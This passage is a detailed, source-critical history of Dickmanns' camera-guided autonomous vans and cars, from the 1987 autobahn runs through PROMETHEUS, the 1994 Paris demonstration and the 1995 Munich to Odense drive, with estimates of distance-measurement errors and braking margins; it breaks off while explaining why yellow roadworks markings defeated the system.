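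According to the reports, the van stayed on the road for more than 20 km on several runs without a driver having to take over. This does not show how closely it followed its lane. An empty carriageway is several metres wider than a single lane, so the van could have crossed a marking and come back without consequence.

How much this shows about the van's reliability depends on the number of runs. If the van had needed help once every 20 km on average, at random moments, it would still have completed 37% of its 20 km runs without help, and three in a row about 5% of the time. If there were three or more runs and the group did not count only the successful ones, the van probably needed help less often than every 20 km. A few runs are not enough to tell whether it needed help every 100 km or every 1,000 km. The reports also do not give the number of attempts that ended early.

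The evidence for the speed is stronger. The speed matches the top speed in the van's data sheet, and the group published it within about a year, with a video of the drive. But all the detailed accounts come from the group, and the press coverage that Dickmanns cites does not fully make up for the lack of independent ones.

### Newspapers, a minister and Detroit

Dickmanns' list of press reports begins with an article in the Swiss daily *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 21 April 1987. It appeared four months before the van reached 96 km/h, so it is not evidence for that record, but it shows that the project had already attracted attention abroad. *Weltbild* followed on 30 December 1987, the technology magazine *Hobby* in 1988 and *National Geographic* in June 1989. In 1988 the BBC science programme *Tomorrow's World* showed a film of about four minutes, *Self Drive Van*, which the timeline lists as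 the first international television report on the van.

In September 1987, a month after VaMoRs' fastest run, the magazine *Motor* reported on an autonomous driving project at Daimler-Benz. According to the translation in CleanTechnica's *1987 Self-Driving Technology*, roadside transmitters would control the car and built-in radar would handle emergency braking. The magazine expected such technology to take over all of the driver's tasks as early as 1995. It still thought the road would need new equipment, although VaMoRs had just driven without any by using cameras.

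The research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, came to Neubiberg in 1988, took a test ride in VaMoRs and gave a press conference about it. This was official recognition but not an independent assessment, because his ministry had funded the group before and was now paying for the joint project with Daimler-Benz. The money may have mattered more than the publicity. Dickmanns writes that the Dingolfing runs greatly helped the group raise outside funds.

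Dickmanns recalls that the docking platform and the van caused a great stir among researchers at conferences in 1986 and 1987. Some of these conferences were on robotics and control, where estimating a state from measurements was familiar. The wider field of artificial intelligence took notice later. On 23 August 1989, Dickmanns gave an invited keynote in a 90-minute session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Detroit and showed several videos of the experiments. Nilsson had described his wheeled robot at the same conference series in 1969, and the 1979 conference had included papers on both Moravec's cart and the Japanese car from Tsukuba.

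## Obstacles, darkness and minor roads, 1988 to 1994

The road VaMoRs drove at Dingolfing in 1987 was new, built to motorway standards, and free of obstacles, junctions and traffic. Between 1988 and 1994 the group tested the van in places that lacked one or more of these advantages. It drove more slowly there than it had in 1987, and the trials are less well documented. For many of them, the record is little more than a date, a speed and a video.

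### Stopping for a rubbish bin at Rastatt

The joint project with Daimler-Benz was called Autonom Mobile Systeme ("autonomous mobile systems"), and UniBwM's part was to improve road safety by detecting obstacles automatically. According to Dickmanns, the group had to fit its vision system to a large bus that the company had kept from an earlier project, and the bus had to drive the company's whole test track at Rastatt by camera. It also had to stop from 40 km/h in front of a stationary rubbish bin of about 0.5 by 1 m. The group demonstrated both tasks in 1988, and VaMoRs also stopped for an obstacle at Rastatt.

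The obstacle program ran on its own group of processors, next to those that followed the road. Dickmanns described it in 1992, and the proceedings *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)* explain how it took over the speed control:

1. Several 16-bit processors search the road ahead for groups of edges above the surface that could belong to a large object.
2. If a group stays stable over several images, the program compares it with a simple general model of an obstacle. This is meant to weed out false alarms.
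3. If the group fits, a 32-bit processor starts to track the object and estimates its distance, speed, sideways position, width and height.
4. The van goes on steering as before, but the program interrupts the normal speed control and brakes.

Tracking took little computing. The program searched vertically along a line midway between the object's left and right edges, then horizontally along a line midway between its top and bottom edges, and used each search to set the starting point for the next. According to *A.3.6.1 Single obstacle detection and avoidance*, a uniformly bright or dark area between the edges helped confirm that they belonged to one object. The camera platform also alternated between vertical and horizontal turns to keep the object centered in the picture.

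The low speed made the task easier. From 40 km/h, VaMoRs could stop within about 11 m at full braking, or 31 m at a gentle 2 m/s². The bin was also easier to see than much of what falls off lorries. Dickmanns (2002) describes the ability as being for "relatively large stationary obstacles", which excludes a plank or a piece of tyre. The accounts omit the number of runs and the number of times a vehicle braked when there was no obstacle. In the 1992 paper, the obstacle program appears among the additions of about 1989, so the vehicles at Rastatt probably used an early version.

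### Distance from one picture

Most groups at the time measured the distance to obstacles with radar or laser range finders. According to Dickmanns, they did not think a single camera could do it.

The simplest clue is the object's lowest edge. Gravity holds the bin on the road, so on flat ground its distance follows from the same geometry as for a lane marking, written here with an angle:

*Z = h / tan α*

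Here *h* is the height of the camera and *α* is the angle of the contact point below the horizontal. With the camera 2 m up and the bin 40 m away, *α* is only 2.9°. A small error *δ* in this angle, in radians, shifts the distance estimate by about *Z² δ / h*. An error of one milliradian (0.06°), or half a pixel at the 500-pixel focal length used in the earlier examples, therefore shifts the estimate by 0.8 m.

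The van's own pitching causes a much larger error. Half a degree of pitch is almost 9 milliradians, which shifts the distance estimate by about 7 m. If the nose rises by that much, the bin appears to be 34 m away, and if it dips, 48 m. Braking makes the nose dip, so the obstacle seems to jump farther away just as the van brakes for it. A controller that relied on each image alone might then release the brakes, which would let the nose rise and make the bin suddenly appear too close.

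Two other errors are smaller but harder to notice. A shallow dip in the road makes the bin, like lane markings, seem too far away. If the program mistakes an edge 20 cm above the ground for the foot of the bin, it calculates a distance of 44 m.

### Many pictures and the van's own motion

Dickmanns and T. Christians described the remedy in 1989, in *Relative 3-D-state Estimation for Autonomous Visual Guidance of Road Vehicles*. It uses the same cycle of prediction and correction as the road filter, with the distance *r* to the object and the object's speed *V_o* among the estimated quantities. The van measures its own speed *V* at the wheels. The model for the distance is then simply

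*dr/dt = V_o − V*

and Dickmanns treats the object's speed as nearly constant and its width and height as fixed.

At 40 km/h and 12.5 pictures a second, the van moves 0.89 m between pictures, so each distance to a stationary bin should be 0.89 m shorter than the last. The filter therefore gives little weight to a reading that jumps by 7 m. Random errors also average out. The van collects ten readings in 0.8 s, and if each is typically wrong by 0.8 m, their combination is typically wrong by about 0.25 m.

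As the van moves, the program can also estimate the bin's distance from how much the bin grows in the picture. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a bin half a metre wide appears 18.75 pixels wide at 40 m and 25 pixels wide at 30 m. The program doesn't need to know the real width. If the van has driven 10 m and the bin's image has grown by a third, the remaining distance is 10 m divided by one third, or 30 m. A dip of the van's nose moves the whole bin up in the picture but hardly changes its width, so the pitching that makes the other estimate unreliable has little effect on this one.

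The growth is a weak clue over short stretches, though. From one picture to the next the bin grows by only 0.4 pixels, too little to distinguish from the noise. Even over the full 10 m, an error of one pixel in the later width changes the result by about 5 m. The filter therefore needs many pictures before the growth is much use, and until then it has to get the distance from the contact point.

Dickmanns calls the method "motion stereo" because the moving van views the object from a series of positions, much as a pair of cameras views it from two. For vehicles, according to *X.1 Achievements with VaMoRs*, the program estimated the width at the beginning and then held it constant to get better dist estimates. Once the bin's true width is known, a one-pixel error in measuring its width in the image shifts the estimated distance by about 2 m at 40 m.

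Averaging cannot remove a persistent error. If the van's nose stays half a degree down throughout braking, every reading of the contact point is wrong in the same direction. The program then has to estimate the pitch angle too, or the camera has to hold its direction while the van tilts. Dickmanns names braking, acceleration and uneven ground as the cases where pitch matters. Keeping the camera on the object also allowed the use of the long lens.

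Dickmanns reported that by early 1992 the system typically detected cars at about 100 m and measured distances around 50 m to within about 5%, or 2.5 m. With a camera 2 m above the road, achieving that accuracy from the contact point alone would have required measuring the angle to within about 0.1°. He thought this performance was good enough for following another vehicle at 50 to 80 km/h as long as it moved smoothly, but he wanted longer lenses for stationary obstacles at high speed.

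In the early 1990s, the vision system was also compared with a laser range finder aimed by hand at a car coming to a stop. *A.3.6.1 Single obstacle detection and avoidance* calls the agreement between the two instruments "quite good" for both distance and relative speed, but gives no error figure. It also states that the software of the time could not reliably detect every kind of vehicle under all conditions.

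The van's recorded stops for obstacles were from 40 km/h, and by 1991 from up to 50 km/h. Nothing suggests that it could stop for an obstacle at anything near its top speed. The published summaries make these results easy to overrate, because *An integrated spatio-temporal approach to automatic visual guidance of autonomous vehicles* (Dickmanns, Mysliwetz and Christians, 1990) reported obstacle detection and speeds of up to 100 km/h in the same abstract.

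### Night, rain and unsealed roads

Dyna-Vision dates the first drives on minor roads at night and in rain to 1988. The van used its normal headlights, according to Dickmanns' description of the system demonstrated in 1991. Darkness helps an edge-finding program in one way, because the sun casts no tree shadows across the road. But headlights limit how far ahead the camera can see, which leaves fewer edges for estimating the road's curvature. Neither account gives a speed for the night drives, so it is unclear how much the van had to slow down.

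Many minor roads have no painted lines. *A.3 Road vehicle guidance* lists sealed roads without markings, some with kerbstones and some without, and unsealed roads whose surface merges raggedly into the shoulder. The program could still use the border of the road, but each edge it found was less trustworthy, so it relied more on the model of a smoothly curving road to decide which short edges belonged together.

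Dyna-Vision gives speeds of up to 50 km/h on unsealed roads in 1990. This is a respectable speed for a heavy van on such a surface, but it leaves little margin for stopping. At full braking the van would stop within 18 m. If loose gravel halved the grip, it would need 35 m, more than the 30 m viewing range assumed in Dickmanns' original plan. Irregular edges also make the centre of the road uncertain. If grass has grown 40 cm into one side, the midpoint between the visible edges shifts by 20 cm, and the van shifts with it.

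Another page on the same website, *X.1 Achievements with VaMoRs*, dates the start of driving on unsealed roads to 1992. The earlier date is more likely, because the entry for 1990 refers to Mysliwetz's thesis of that year. The later date may apply to dirt roads with no clear boundary, since that page illustrates its entry with a track through a park.

Tight bends were another difficulty on minor roads. *Road and relative ego-state recognition* (Behringer, Holt and Dickmanns, 1992) reported that by the middle of 1992 the group had demonstrated its system on bends with a radius of 40 m or less. The demonstrations used VaMoRs and VITA, Daimler-Benz's similar van. The same software handled marked and unmarked roads.

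### Turning onto a side road

Following a road, even a winding one, means correcting small errors, but to turn at a junction the van has to leave the road it has been measuring for one it has barely seen. VaMoRs had to turn its wheels by about 19° to follow a curve with a 10 m radius, compared with 0.4° for an autobahn bend with a 500 m radius.

*A.3 Road vehicle guidance* outlines the procedure. While approaching, the system estimates the distance to the side road, its width and the angle at which it branches off. At the right moment it starts a prepared sequence of steering movements that fits these values. Engineers call this feed-forward control because the sequence runs without waiting for an error to appear. Towards the end of the turn, the system measures the new road and adds the usual corrections. The prepared sequence steers the van through the part of the turn where there is least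 to measure, but any error in the estimated angle or distance puts the van off course, and the system has to correct this at the end.

Dyna-Vision lists turns onto "previously unknown cross roads" under 1990, but that date is doubtful. The thesis it cites comes later in its numbering than Schiehlen's 1995 thesis on the camera platform, and the examples in *X.1 Achievements with VaMoRs* are a right turn on a taxiway with lane markings in 1996 and a left turn on a dirt road in 2001. In 1995 the group also said it still had to develop recognition of crossroads whose width and angle were not known in advance. The system could handle crossroads to a limited extent by 1991, even at night. In these early turns it probably had advance information about the rough type of junction, and "unknown" may only mean that nobody had stored the junction's exact position.

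According to Dickmanns, the most demanding task the group had demonstrated was linking such turns into a journey over a network of roads. He described it as "yet far from robust real-life applicability".

### Holding the camera still

When a van brakes hard, its cameras tilt forward. This spoils distance estimates, blurs the picture and can push a distant object out of the long lens's narrow view. In 1993 the group showed that VaMoRs could keep its cameras pointing in the same direction while it braked.

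Images alone come too late to keep the camera steady when the vehicle pitches. Dickmanns put the delay between taking an image and having an estimate from it at 100 to 300 ms. If the nose dips by 1° in half a second and the correction trails by 200 ms, the camera is still 0.4° off, enough to shift the estimated position of an obstacle 40 m away by almost 6 m. The inertial sensors the group had tested in the simulator have almost no delay, so the platform can use them to turn the camera at the same rate as the vehicle pitches, in the opposite direction.

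Cheap inertial sensors drift, however. An error of only 0.1° per second adds up to half a degree in five seconds, which brings back the 7 m error. Vision can help because its estimates, though slow, do not drift. The system holds the camera on a clearly visible stationary feature, and any slow movement of that feature in the picture reveals the sensor's error. In dense traffic or on a featureless stretch of road, there may be few stationary things to track.

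J. Schiehlen and Dickmanns presented the camera platform in a 1993 paper, listed in *H.3 Pointing platforms*. The demonstration covered braking, so it is weaker evidence of how the platform would perform on rough ground, where a van rolls and shakes as well as pitches.

### A glance at a traffic sign

The same platform could also move the cameras quickly on purpose, much as the human eye jumps to something of interest, rests on it and jumps back. Such a jump is called a saccade. In 1994 VaMoRs made one towards a roadside traffic sign while driving at 50 km/h.

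The wide-angle camera could pick up a sign well off to the side, but only the long lens showed it large enough to read. *Saccadic traffic sign recognition and high-resolution imaging with a bifocal camera set* gives the timing of the saccade, the quick turn of the camera platform that pointed the long lens at the sign. The program detected the sign at about 17° to the side, and five images later it had worked out how the sign was moving through the image. It then triggered the saccade. Two images, or 80 ms, were completely blurred. The program searched again and found the sign six cycles later. After following it for a few images, the program stored one from the long-focus camera and turned the platform back. The whole process took about three quarters of a second, in which the van travelled about 10 m.

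If the sign stood 5 m to the side, it was only 16 m ahead when the program detected it. The van would pass it 1.2 s later, which left no time for a second attempt.

While the cameras turned, a signal switched the programs tracking the road and other objects to prediction alone, as Dickmanns and Graefe had proposed in 1988. Dickmanns allowed about 150 ms, or four cycles, for a 20° camera turn. At 50 km/h the van covers about 2 m in that time, much less than it could drive on prediction alone.

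In the 1994 trial, the system found a speed-limit sign from its edges, without knowing beforehand where it stood, and took a sharp picture of it for later interpretation. The van did not read the limit or obey it. In his paper on the 4-D approach, written shortly before, Dickmanns still described reading signs on the autobahn as a capability to be added.

### Permission to drive in public traffic

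In 1992 VaMoRs received permission to drive itself in public traffic on all types of roads, with at least three people on board. Dickmanns says this was possible only because the van, which belonged to the university of the armed forces, had a military number plate, beginning with a Y, and so needed no civil permit. The officer responsible for the safety and licensing of military vehicles made the decision, after watching the project for six years. Dickmanns writes that the officer appreciated the care of the safety crew.

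To change lanes, the driver had to check that the neighbouring lane was free and then press a key. *An All-Transputer Visual Autobahn-Autopilot/copilot*, published in 1993, described a program that tracked two other vehicles at a time. The group called it "partly validated" in normal autobahn traffic.

Detecting vehicles that partly hid one another was still a research problem. Schmid's *Recognition of Partially Occluded Moving Objects* reports that the existing detection program could start only on a single vehicle in full view. Schmid had tested his extension for half-hidden vehicles only on computer-generated scenes. In these scenes, the typical error in distance was about twice as large for a half-hidden vehicle, and the program took about 20 cycles to decide whether a second vehicle was present. At 80 ms a cycle, that is 1.6 s, in which a car at 80 km/h travels 36 m.

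A paper for a conference that began on 29 June 1992 confirms that the group drove in public that year. In it, Behringer and colleagues reported tests in real traffic, including autonomous driving on an autobahn at up to 85 km/h. They do not name the vehicle in their summary, but it may have been VITA, because VaMoRs could reach only about 80 km/h after its 1991 refit. That would weaken the number-plate explanation, since a van owned by Daimler-Benz would presumably have needed some other approval. Dickmanns counted more than 2,000 km in normal autobahn traffic for the two vans together, but only starting in September 1992, so the earlier drives may have been trials before regular testing began.

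Dickmanns also claims that VaMoRs was the first road vehicle anywhere with such permission. This is plausible but rests on his word. The claim also concerns only permits, so a group working where nobody demanded one could have driven in traffic earlier. By 1992, Dean Pomerleau's neural network at Carnegie Mellon University was steering a vehicle in normal motorway traffic while a human controlled the speed. VaMoRs controlled both steering and speed, so the claim is safest if limited to vehicles officially allowed to steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on public roads.

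The van was allowed on every type of road, but that did not mean it could handle every type of traffic. The public drives for which figures were reported took place on the autobahn. Eighteen years later, a university car called Leonie drove itself on the inner ring road of Braunschweig, and *Stadtpilot*, by Nothdurft, Hecker and colleagues, still described it as one of the first vehicles in the world to do so in real city traffic. Leonie had no officer to vouch for it, and the paper also covers the legal questions and the approval process.

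## PROMETHEUS and the passenger cars

PROMETHEUS ("Programme for a European Traffic with Highest Efficiency and Unprecedented Safety") was a European research programme that ran from 1986 to 1994. In it, carmakers, suppliers and universities looked for ways to make road traffic safer and smoother. Self-driving cars were only a small part of the programme, but it funded UniBwM's work to move its vision system from a van into a passenger car.

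### Partners, sub-projects and money

Daimler-Benz started PROMETHEUS in 1985. Commercial Motor's *Mercedes invests in safety* (1986) reported the company's guiding idea that most traffic problems came from a lack of communication between road users. This idea pointed more towards electronic links between cars than towards self-driving cars.

The project became part of EUREKA, a framework for joint European research that the French president François Mitterrand had proposed in April 1985, partly in response to the American missile defence programme. EUREKA approved projects, but as Sandholtz (1992) explains in *High-Tech Europe*, its secretariat of seven people had no funds to grant, and participants had to ask their own governments for money.

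PROMETHEUS began on 1 October 1986 with a year of planning, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament. Only carmakers could join in their own right. Four joined from West Germany and three from France, and one British company represented Austin Rover, Jaguar and Rolls-Royce. Suppliers and universities supported the carmakers.

The programme had seven sub-projects. Three were industrial and dealt with computers that assist the driver (Pro-Car), communication between vehicles (Pro-Net) and communication between vehicles and the roadside (Pro-Road). The other four were for basic research and covered artificial intelligence (Pro-Art), special chips (Pro-Chip), communication standards (Pro-Com) and traffic scenarios (Pro-Gen). UniBwM worked in Pro-Art.

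EUREKA's project register puts the official total for PROMETHEUS at €749 million. The University of Portsmouth's *European Eureka Project* calls this "funding" and puts the university's own share at £513,450. Since EUREKA had no money to give, the figure must be the combined cost to companies and governments. Beste, Kälke and Tschätsch (2000), in *15 Jahre EUREKA*, a brochure of the German research ministry, put the budget at more than DM 1 billion. Carmakers paid two thirds and governments the rest, including DM 133 million from the German ministry. The two totals are compatible, since €749 million is about DM 1.46 billion at the official rate of 1.96 marks to the euro. Cerritos College's *European ITS Program* gives $700 million, which is of the same order.

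Government support varied widely by country. CORDIS's *State aid for Italian companies participating in the EUREKA-PROMETHEUS project* reports that Italy planned to cover about 34% of the eligible costs of four companies in the second phase. British industry had received £4.5 million by March 1993, according to Hansard.

### Cables or cameras

According to Dickmanns, the partners first intended to steer cars by the magnetic field of cables buried in the road, a method engineers had tried since the 1950s. He had already argued for cameras in *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* (Dickmanns, 1986), presented that June at a symposium in Amalfi, Italy. Cameras need no additional installations, he argued, because they use the markings and signs already provided for human drivers. Carmakers could therefore introduce them gradually, and equipped cars could share the road with ordinary ones. Cables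 would have to be laid under the motorways before the first buyer got any benefit, and there would be little reason to lay them before many cars had the equipment.

His second argument was that vision shows the road ahead. A coil on the bumper measures only the car's current distance from the cable. At 108 km/h, a camera that sees 30 m of road gives one second's notice of a bend. A cable could also carry a coded warning of the bend, but not of a car that has just braked. The same cameras could also be used to look for obstacles, brake lights and traffic signs.

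Cables had the clear advantage of working in fog, in darkness and under snow. Dickmanns partly conceded this when he suggested that infrared or radar sensors might later help at night and in bad weather.

The Amalfi paper was cautious about how soon cars would drive themselves. Dickmanns put autonomous guidance "one or two decades away" and proposed three kinds of function:

- **Information.** The car reads traffic signs and displays them, for example as a red zone on the speedometer that starts at the current speed limit.
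- **Monitoring.** The computer works out how it would drive and warns the driver who departs too far from that, perhaps because he is falling asleep.
- **Control.** The car first keeps its lane at constant speed, then also adjusts its speed to the traffic, then overtakes, and finally finds its own way to the destination.

As in his own research, he wanted to start on motorways and to move on to country roads only after long experience.

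Dickmanns wrote that whenever human and computer shared the driving, the driver would bear "the burden of ultimate responsibility". In the monitoring mode, the computer was never to intervene, so that the legal position stayed clear. A recorder like those in airliners would store the last seconds before an accident. But he wrote that once the car controlled both steering and speed, the driver had "become a passenger" for that part of the journey. A passenger who is reading cannot easily take responsibility for what the car does. Dickmanns saw this legal problem even with a simple display. If it showed the wrong speed limit, the driver would blame the manufacturer, while the police and the courts might blame the driver.

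### How the programme came to choose cameras

In *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*, Dickmanns writes that the 1987 autobahn runs led the PROMETHEUS partners to include computer vision, on the initiative of Daimler-Benz, and to drop the work on buried wires. The timing fits his account, because the van reached its top speed in August 1987, near the end of the planning year.

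However, the runs probably confirmed a choice that was already under way. Dickmanns wrote a review of the state of the art for Pro-Art in 1987. It was numbered as his institute's second internal report of that year, so he had probably finished it before August. He also traces UniBwM's part in Pro-Art to its first cooperation with Daimler-Benz, which depended on the skidpan demonstration of December 1986. The Eduard Rhein Stiftung places the invitation from Daimler-Benz's technology chief after the autobahn run, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier demonstration.

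Cameras had other supporters in industry, including the large supplier Bosch, which backed them for its own reasons. Hans-Hellmut Nagel, who led a vision group in Karlsruhe, recalls in the Deutsches Museum's *The Project DARVIN* that in the early 1980s he proposed to Bosch a car with cameras behind the windscreen. Bosch commissioned the work from the Fraunhofer institute where he did his research. Nagel does not mention cables or a decisive test run, so his account neither confirms nor contradicts Dickmanns on that point.

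The programme still sought to equip the road. CORDIS describes the programme's ultimate aim as vehicles that exchange data with a control network built into the road, and Pro-Road continued to develop roadside communication. Dickmanns' claim is therefore plausible if it refers only to cables for steering.

### Why managers preferred to assist the driver

The carmakers had chosen cameras, but according to Dickmanns, senior managers did not accept self-driving as a goal of PROMETHEUS until 1991. He relies on later assessments by others, including one that Braess and Reichart published in a German car-engineering journal in 1995. *Computer Vision for Support of Road Vehicle Drivers*, a survey of the field, calls their assessment "very well balanced". Researchers in Pro-Art worked towards autonomous driving anyway, and Dickmanns had named it in his final report on the planning phase.

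One reason for the managers' reluctance was liability. A driver who ignores a warning and crashes is at fault, but the manufacturer may be at fault if the car was steering. Dickmanns writes that all carmakers turned to assistance systems because nobody had resolved this question for civilian vehicles. Another reason was cost, since even in 1994 the vision equipment cost more than the luxury car that carried it.

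Reliability was a third. A lane-departure warning system that misses one departure in ten is still useful because a human is steering all the time, but a car that steers itself has to get every bend right. Nagel's group therefore worked on driver assistance. It wrote that an autopilot would have to be far more reliable than an average human driver, and it did not think anyone could yet estimate when, or whether, one would be possible.

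Driver assistance also fitted what the carmakers had promised. Walter Ziegler, the project manager at Mercedes-Benz, described the task as integrating new technologies into road traffic, according to Automobile and American Life (2016). He and his colleagues had started with questions about accidents, congestion and the environment, and cars could help with all three without driving themselves.

### Following a car in Turin

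The carmakers' board members met in Turin in 1991 to see intermediate results. Daimler-Benz brought VITA ("Vision Technology Application"), a seven-ton van with a pair of cameras like those in VaMoRs and no radar or laser. A manufacturer had built a copy of the improved BVV 2 for it, and UniBwM supplied the software. On Fiat's test site the van kept its lane and followed a car at speeds from 0 to 60 km/h, slowing and stopping when the car did. The group had rehearsed all of these maneuvers with VaMoRs.

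The van kept a distance that grew with its speed. German drivers learn to leave half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 30 m at 60 km/h, or 1.8 s of driving. The sources do not give the van's own rule, but with a gap of that size, the delay in processing images would do little harm. If both vehicles brake equally hard and the van starts 0.3 s late, the longest delay Dickmanns gives for an estimate from images, the gap shrinks by only 5 m. The car in front also makes the task easier by showing that the road up to its rear bumper is clear. VITA therefore had a simpler task than a van that comes upon a stationary object with no car ahead of it.

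Other teams showed vehicles with radar and laser sensors, and Dickmanns credits these combined results with changing the managers' minds. Daimler-Benz's top management now asked for a passenger car for the final demonstration in 1994, with guests on board. Dickmanns recalls that his group agreed to try if the project paid for twenty researchers, and that the group was surprised to get the money.

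Turin seems to have changed Daimler-Benz's position rather than the whole programme's. CAISOR's *Prometheus Project* (2005), a page by Swedish researchers who had joined out of interest in vehicle autonomy, reports that at the same stage, half-time, the directors of the Swedish branch turned instead to "very short-term goals", and the researchers withdrew except for a minor role. Even at Daimler-Benz, the official aim remained modest. Beste and colleagues describe VITA as an autopilot that can brake, accelerate and steer, but they say its real purpose is to prevent collisions and support drivers without replacing them.

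### The other German vision groups

Daimler-Benz also worked with Nagel's group and with Werner von Seelen's in Bochum. Von Seelen's group developed a method for detecting the car ahead by its symmetry, since the left half of a car's rear is nearly a mirror image of the right. The method needed no stored model of the car's shape, whereas Dickmanns' method depended on models.

Nagel's first test vehicle closely resembled VaMoRs. Dickmanns allowed the company that had converted his van to convert another for Karlsruhe, also with a diesel generator. But Nagel was interested in city streets, where the van used data from a navigation system to interpret its camera images. After tests on its own site, the institute got permission to drive on nearby streets with a driver ready to take over. It also demonstrated the van in the centre of Hildesheim, on roads the city closed for the purpose, and presented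 the results in 1992.

At about the same time, the institute converted a BMW estate car, which then drove automatically on the motorway between Karlsruhe and Munich. According to the Deutsches Museum page, the driver touched the wheel only in a few critical situations. Nagel gives no distances, speeds or number of interventions, so one cannot compare the BMW's performance with that of Dickmanns' cars.

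### Two second-hand Mercedes

For the final demonstration, UniBwM and Daimler-Benz each bought a used Mercedes 500 SEL, a large sedan. UniBwM's car became VaMP and Daimler-Benz's became VITA-2. Daimler-Benz fitted both with the motors and sensors for automatic control, while UniBwM built the camera platforms and wrote the software for communication and vision.

Smaller electronics had made the move possible. The van's generator could supply almost 10 kW, whereas the new vision system needed less than 2 kW. Its processors were transputers, European microprocessors with four direct links to their neighbours. Unlike BVV 2's processors, they could pass entire small images to one another, so the group no longer had to store images as windows. VaMP used up to 60 transputers, 16-bit for finding edges and 32-bit for calculating.

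Each car had four miniature cameras on two platforms, one behind the windscreen and one facing backwards. Each platform held one camera with an 8 mm lens and one with a 24 mm lens. The platforms could turn left and right but not up and down, so they could follow a bend but could not compensate for the car's nose dipping under braking.

The software worked in stages:

1. Groups of processors search the images for edges, 12.5 times a second.
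2. Other processors look for combinations of edges that could be a vehicle. The dark area underneath turned out to be the most distinctive sign of one.
3. The program tracks each candidate for a few images before it accepts it. It then enters the estimated position, speed and size in a shared database.
4. The programs that judge the traffic situation and choose a manoeuvre use only this database, which holds between a hundredth and a thousandth of the original data.

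The program modelled only the lowest metre of each vehicle, because reflections in the windows above would have spoiled the estimate. It assumed flat ground, estimated a vehicle's width at the start and then held it constant, as in VaMoRs. Dyna-Vision states that it could track up to five vehicles in front and five behind, while *The Prometheus project* (Billington, 2018) gives six in total. Dyna-Vision's figure is more reliable, because Billington also places the 60 transputers in the first van, which had a different computer.

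The two cars handled traffic alongside differently. VITA-2 had seven additional pairs of cameras for measuring distance by triangulation, three on each side and one at the front, though UniBwM's software did not use the side cameras. VaMP had no side cameras, so an overtaking car disappeared from the rear view before reappearing in the front view. If the gap between the two views was 15 m long and the other car was 20 km/h faster, it was out of sight for 2.7 s. If it slowed to VaMP's speed, it could stay hidden indefinitely. The program therefore had to record that a car had entered the gap and treat the lane as occupied until the car came out. Dickmanns notes that this works for only one neighbouring lane, presumably because a car could move over from the lane beyond without being seen.

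VITA-2 had all its electronics in the boot and could carry three guests. In VaMP some of the equipment took up the back seat, which left room for one guest.

### Lane changes near Paris

The cars drove on the A1 motorway near Charles de Gaulle airport in September and October 1994. In normal three-lane traffic they reached 130 km/h, the French speed limit, with guests on board. They kept their lane, followed other vehicles down to a full stop, and changed lanes to overtake. Dickmanns puts the total distance at well over 1,000 km. His earlier article gives "thousands of kilometers", but he repeated the lower figure in 2024, and it is the safer figure.

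VaMP used its front and rear cameras to check whether the next lane was free, then proposed a lane change. The safety driver checked the lane himself and set the indicator to approve the change, and the car carried out the manoeuvre.

One of the videos shows VaMP in the right-hand lane behind a bus. With the driver's permission, it starts to move left and accelerates. The bus then pulls out as well. VaMP completes its lane change but eases off the throttle and follows the bus in the middle lane. It detects that the left lane is also free, requests permission again, and overtakes after the driver has set the indicator a second time. Once the bus is far enough behind, VaMP returns to the right in the same way. A fixed sequence of movements could not have coped with the bus, so the video is good evidence that the program reassessed the traffic during a manoeuvre. It is weaker evidence that the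 car could have changed lanes safely without the driver. That depends on how often he refused a lane change it proposed, which the accounts do not record.

At 130 km/h the car moved 2.9 m between images. Dickmanns considered its distance estimates reliable up to at least about 80 m. That was more than enough for approaching a lorry travelling at 90 km/h, because gentle braking at 3 m/s² would remove the 40 km/h speed difference within about 21 m of closing distance. But to stop for a stationary vehicle, the car would have needed about 81 m even when braking hard at 8 m/s², before counting any delay. At full speed, avoiding a broken-down car in the lane therefore depended mainly on the safety driver.

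Dickmanns writes that VaMP and VITA-2 were the only vehicles in PROMETHEUS that could drive themselves by machine vision in three-lane traffic. He is judging his competitors here, though Billington similarly credits the project with the first truly self-driving cars. Dickmanns acknowledges that the manoeuvres worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

### From Munich to Odense

In the next, much longer test, in November 1995, VaMP drove from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark, and back. The group wanted statistics on the system's performance over a long journey and a response to Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5, which had crossed the United States that year with only its steering automated.

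No new generation of transputers had appeared, so the group used Motorola PowerPC processors to detect vehicles, while transputers still tracked the road. The new processors were ten times as fast, which let the group double the image rate to 25 a second and cut the number of processors to a fifth. The program searched 26 vertical strips, covering about a third of the image, and found up to 180 edges. It grouped these into at most 20 outlines and then into at most five vehicles, each described by 18 numbers.

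The new system had only the forward-looking cameras, so VaMP could not check for traffic from behind. The safety driver decided on lane changes and started them with the indicator. The car then steered by itself, but lane changes were less automated than in Paris. *Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites*, on Dickmanns' website, reports more than 400 of these lane changes.

According to Dickmanns, the car drove more than 1,600 km automatically, about 95% of the distance on which the group tried the system. Billington gives 1,758 km for the journey. If he means the distance on which the group tried the system, the figures agree, since 95% of 1,758 km is 1,670 km. The whole trip must have been longer, because the drive between Munich and Odense is about 1,100 km each way. Billington also gives the destination as Copenhagen, well beyond Odense.

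The longest stretch without intervention was close to 160 km, and four others exceeded 100 km. These five total at least 500 km, or 30% of the automatic distance. Many of the others were very short, and a commonly quoted average is 9 km between interventions. The failures came in clusters, mostly at roadworks, where the system hardly worked at all, so it performed much better on open road than the average suggests.

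VaMP mostly stayed within 20 cm of its intended line, which Dickmanns considers at least as good as a human driver. The group had published no such measurements for VaMoRs in 1987.

The car reached a top speed of nearly 180 km/h on an empty stretch across the Lüneburg Heath in northern Germany. The speed log shows that it had earlier braked by itself from 120 to 60 km/h behind a lorry. When the road was clear, the safety driver set the desired speed to 160 km/h, then 170 and 180. About a minute after the braking, he interrupted the automatic control. Dickmanns suggests that the driver did not trust the system to see far enough. He had good reason, because a car at 180 km/h needs about 156 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s², nearly twice the 80 m at which distance estimates had been reliable in Paris.

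### Why yellow lines defeated the system

At German roadworks, temporary yellow markings take precedence over the white ones, which often stay on the road. VaMP's cameras were black and white, so both kinds of line looked the same in their images.

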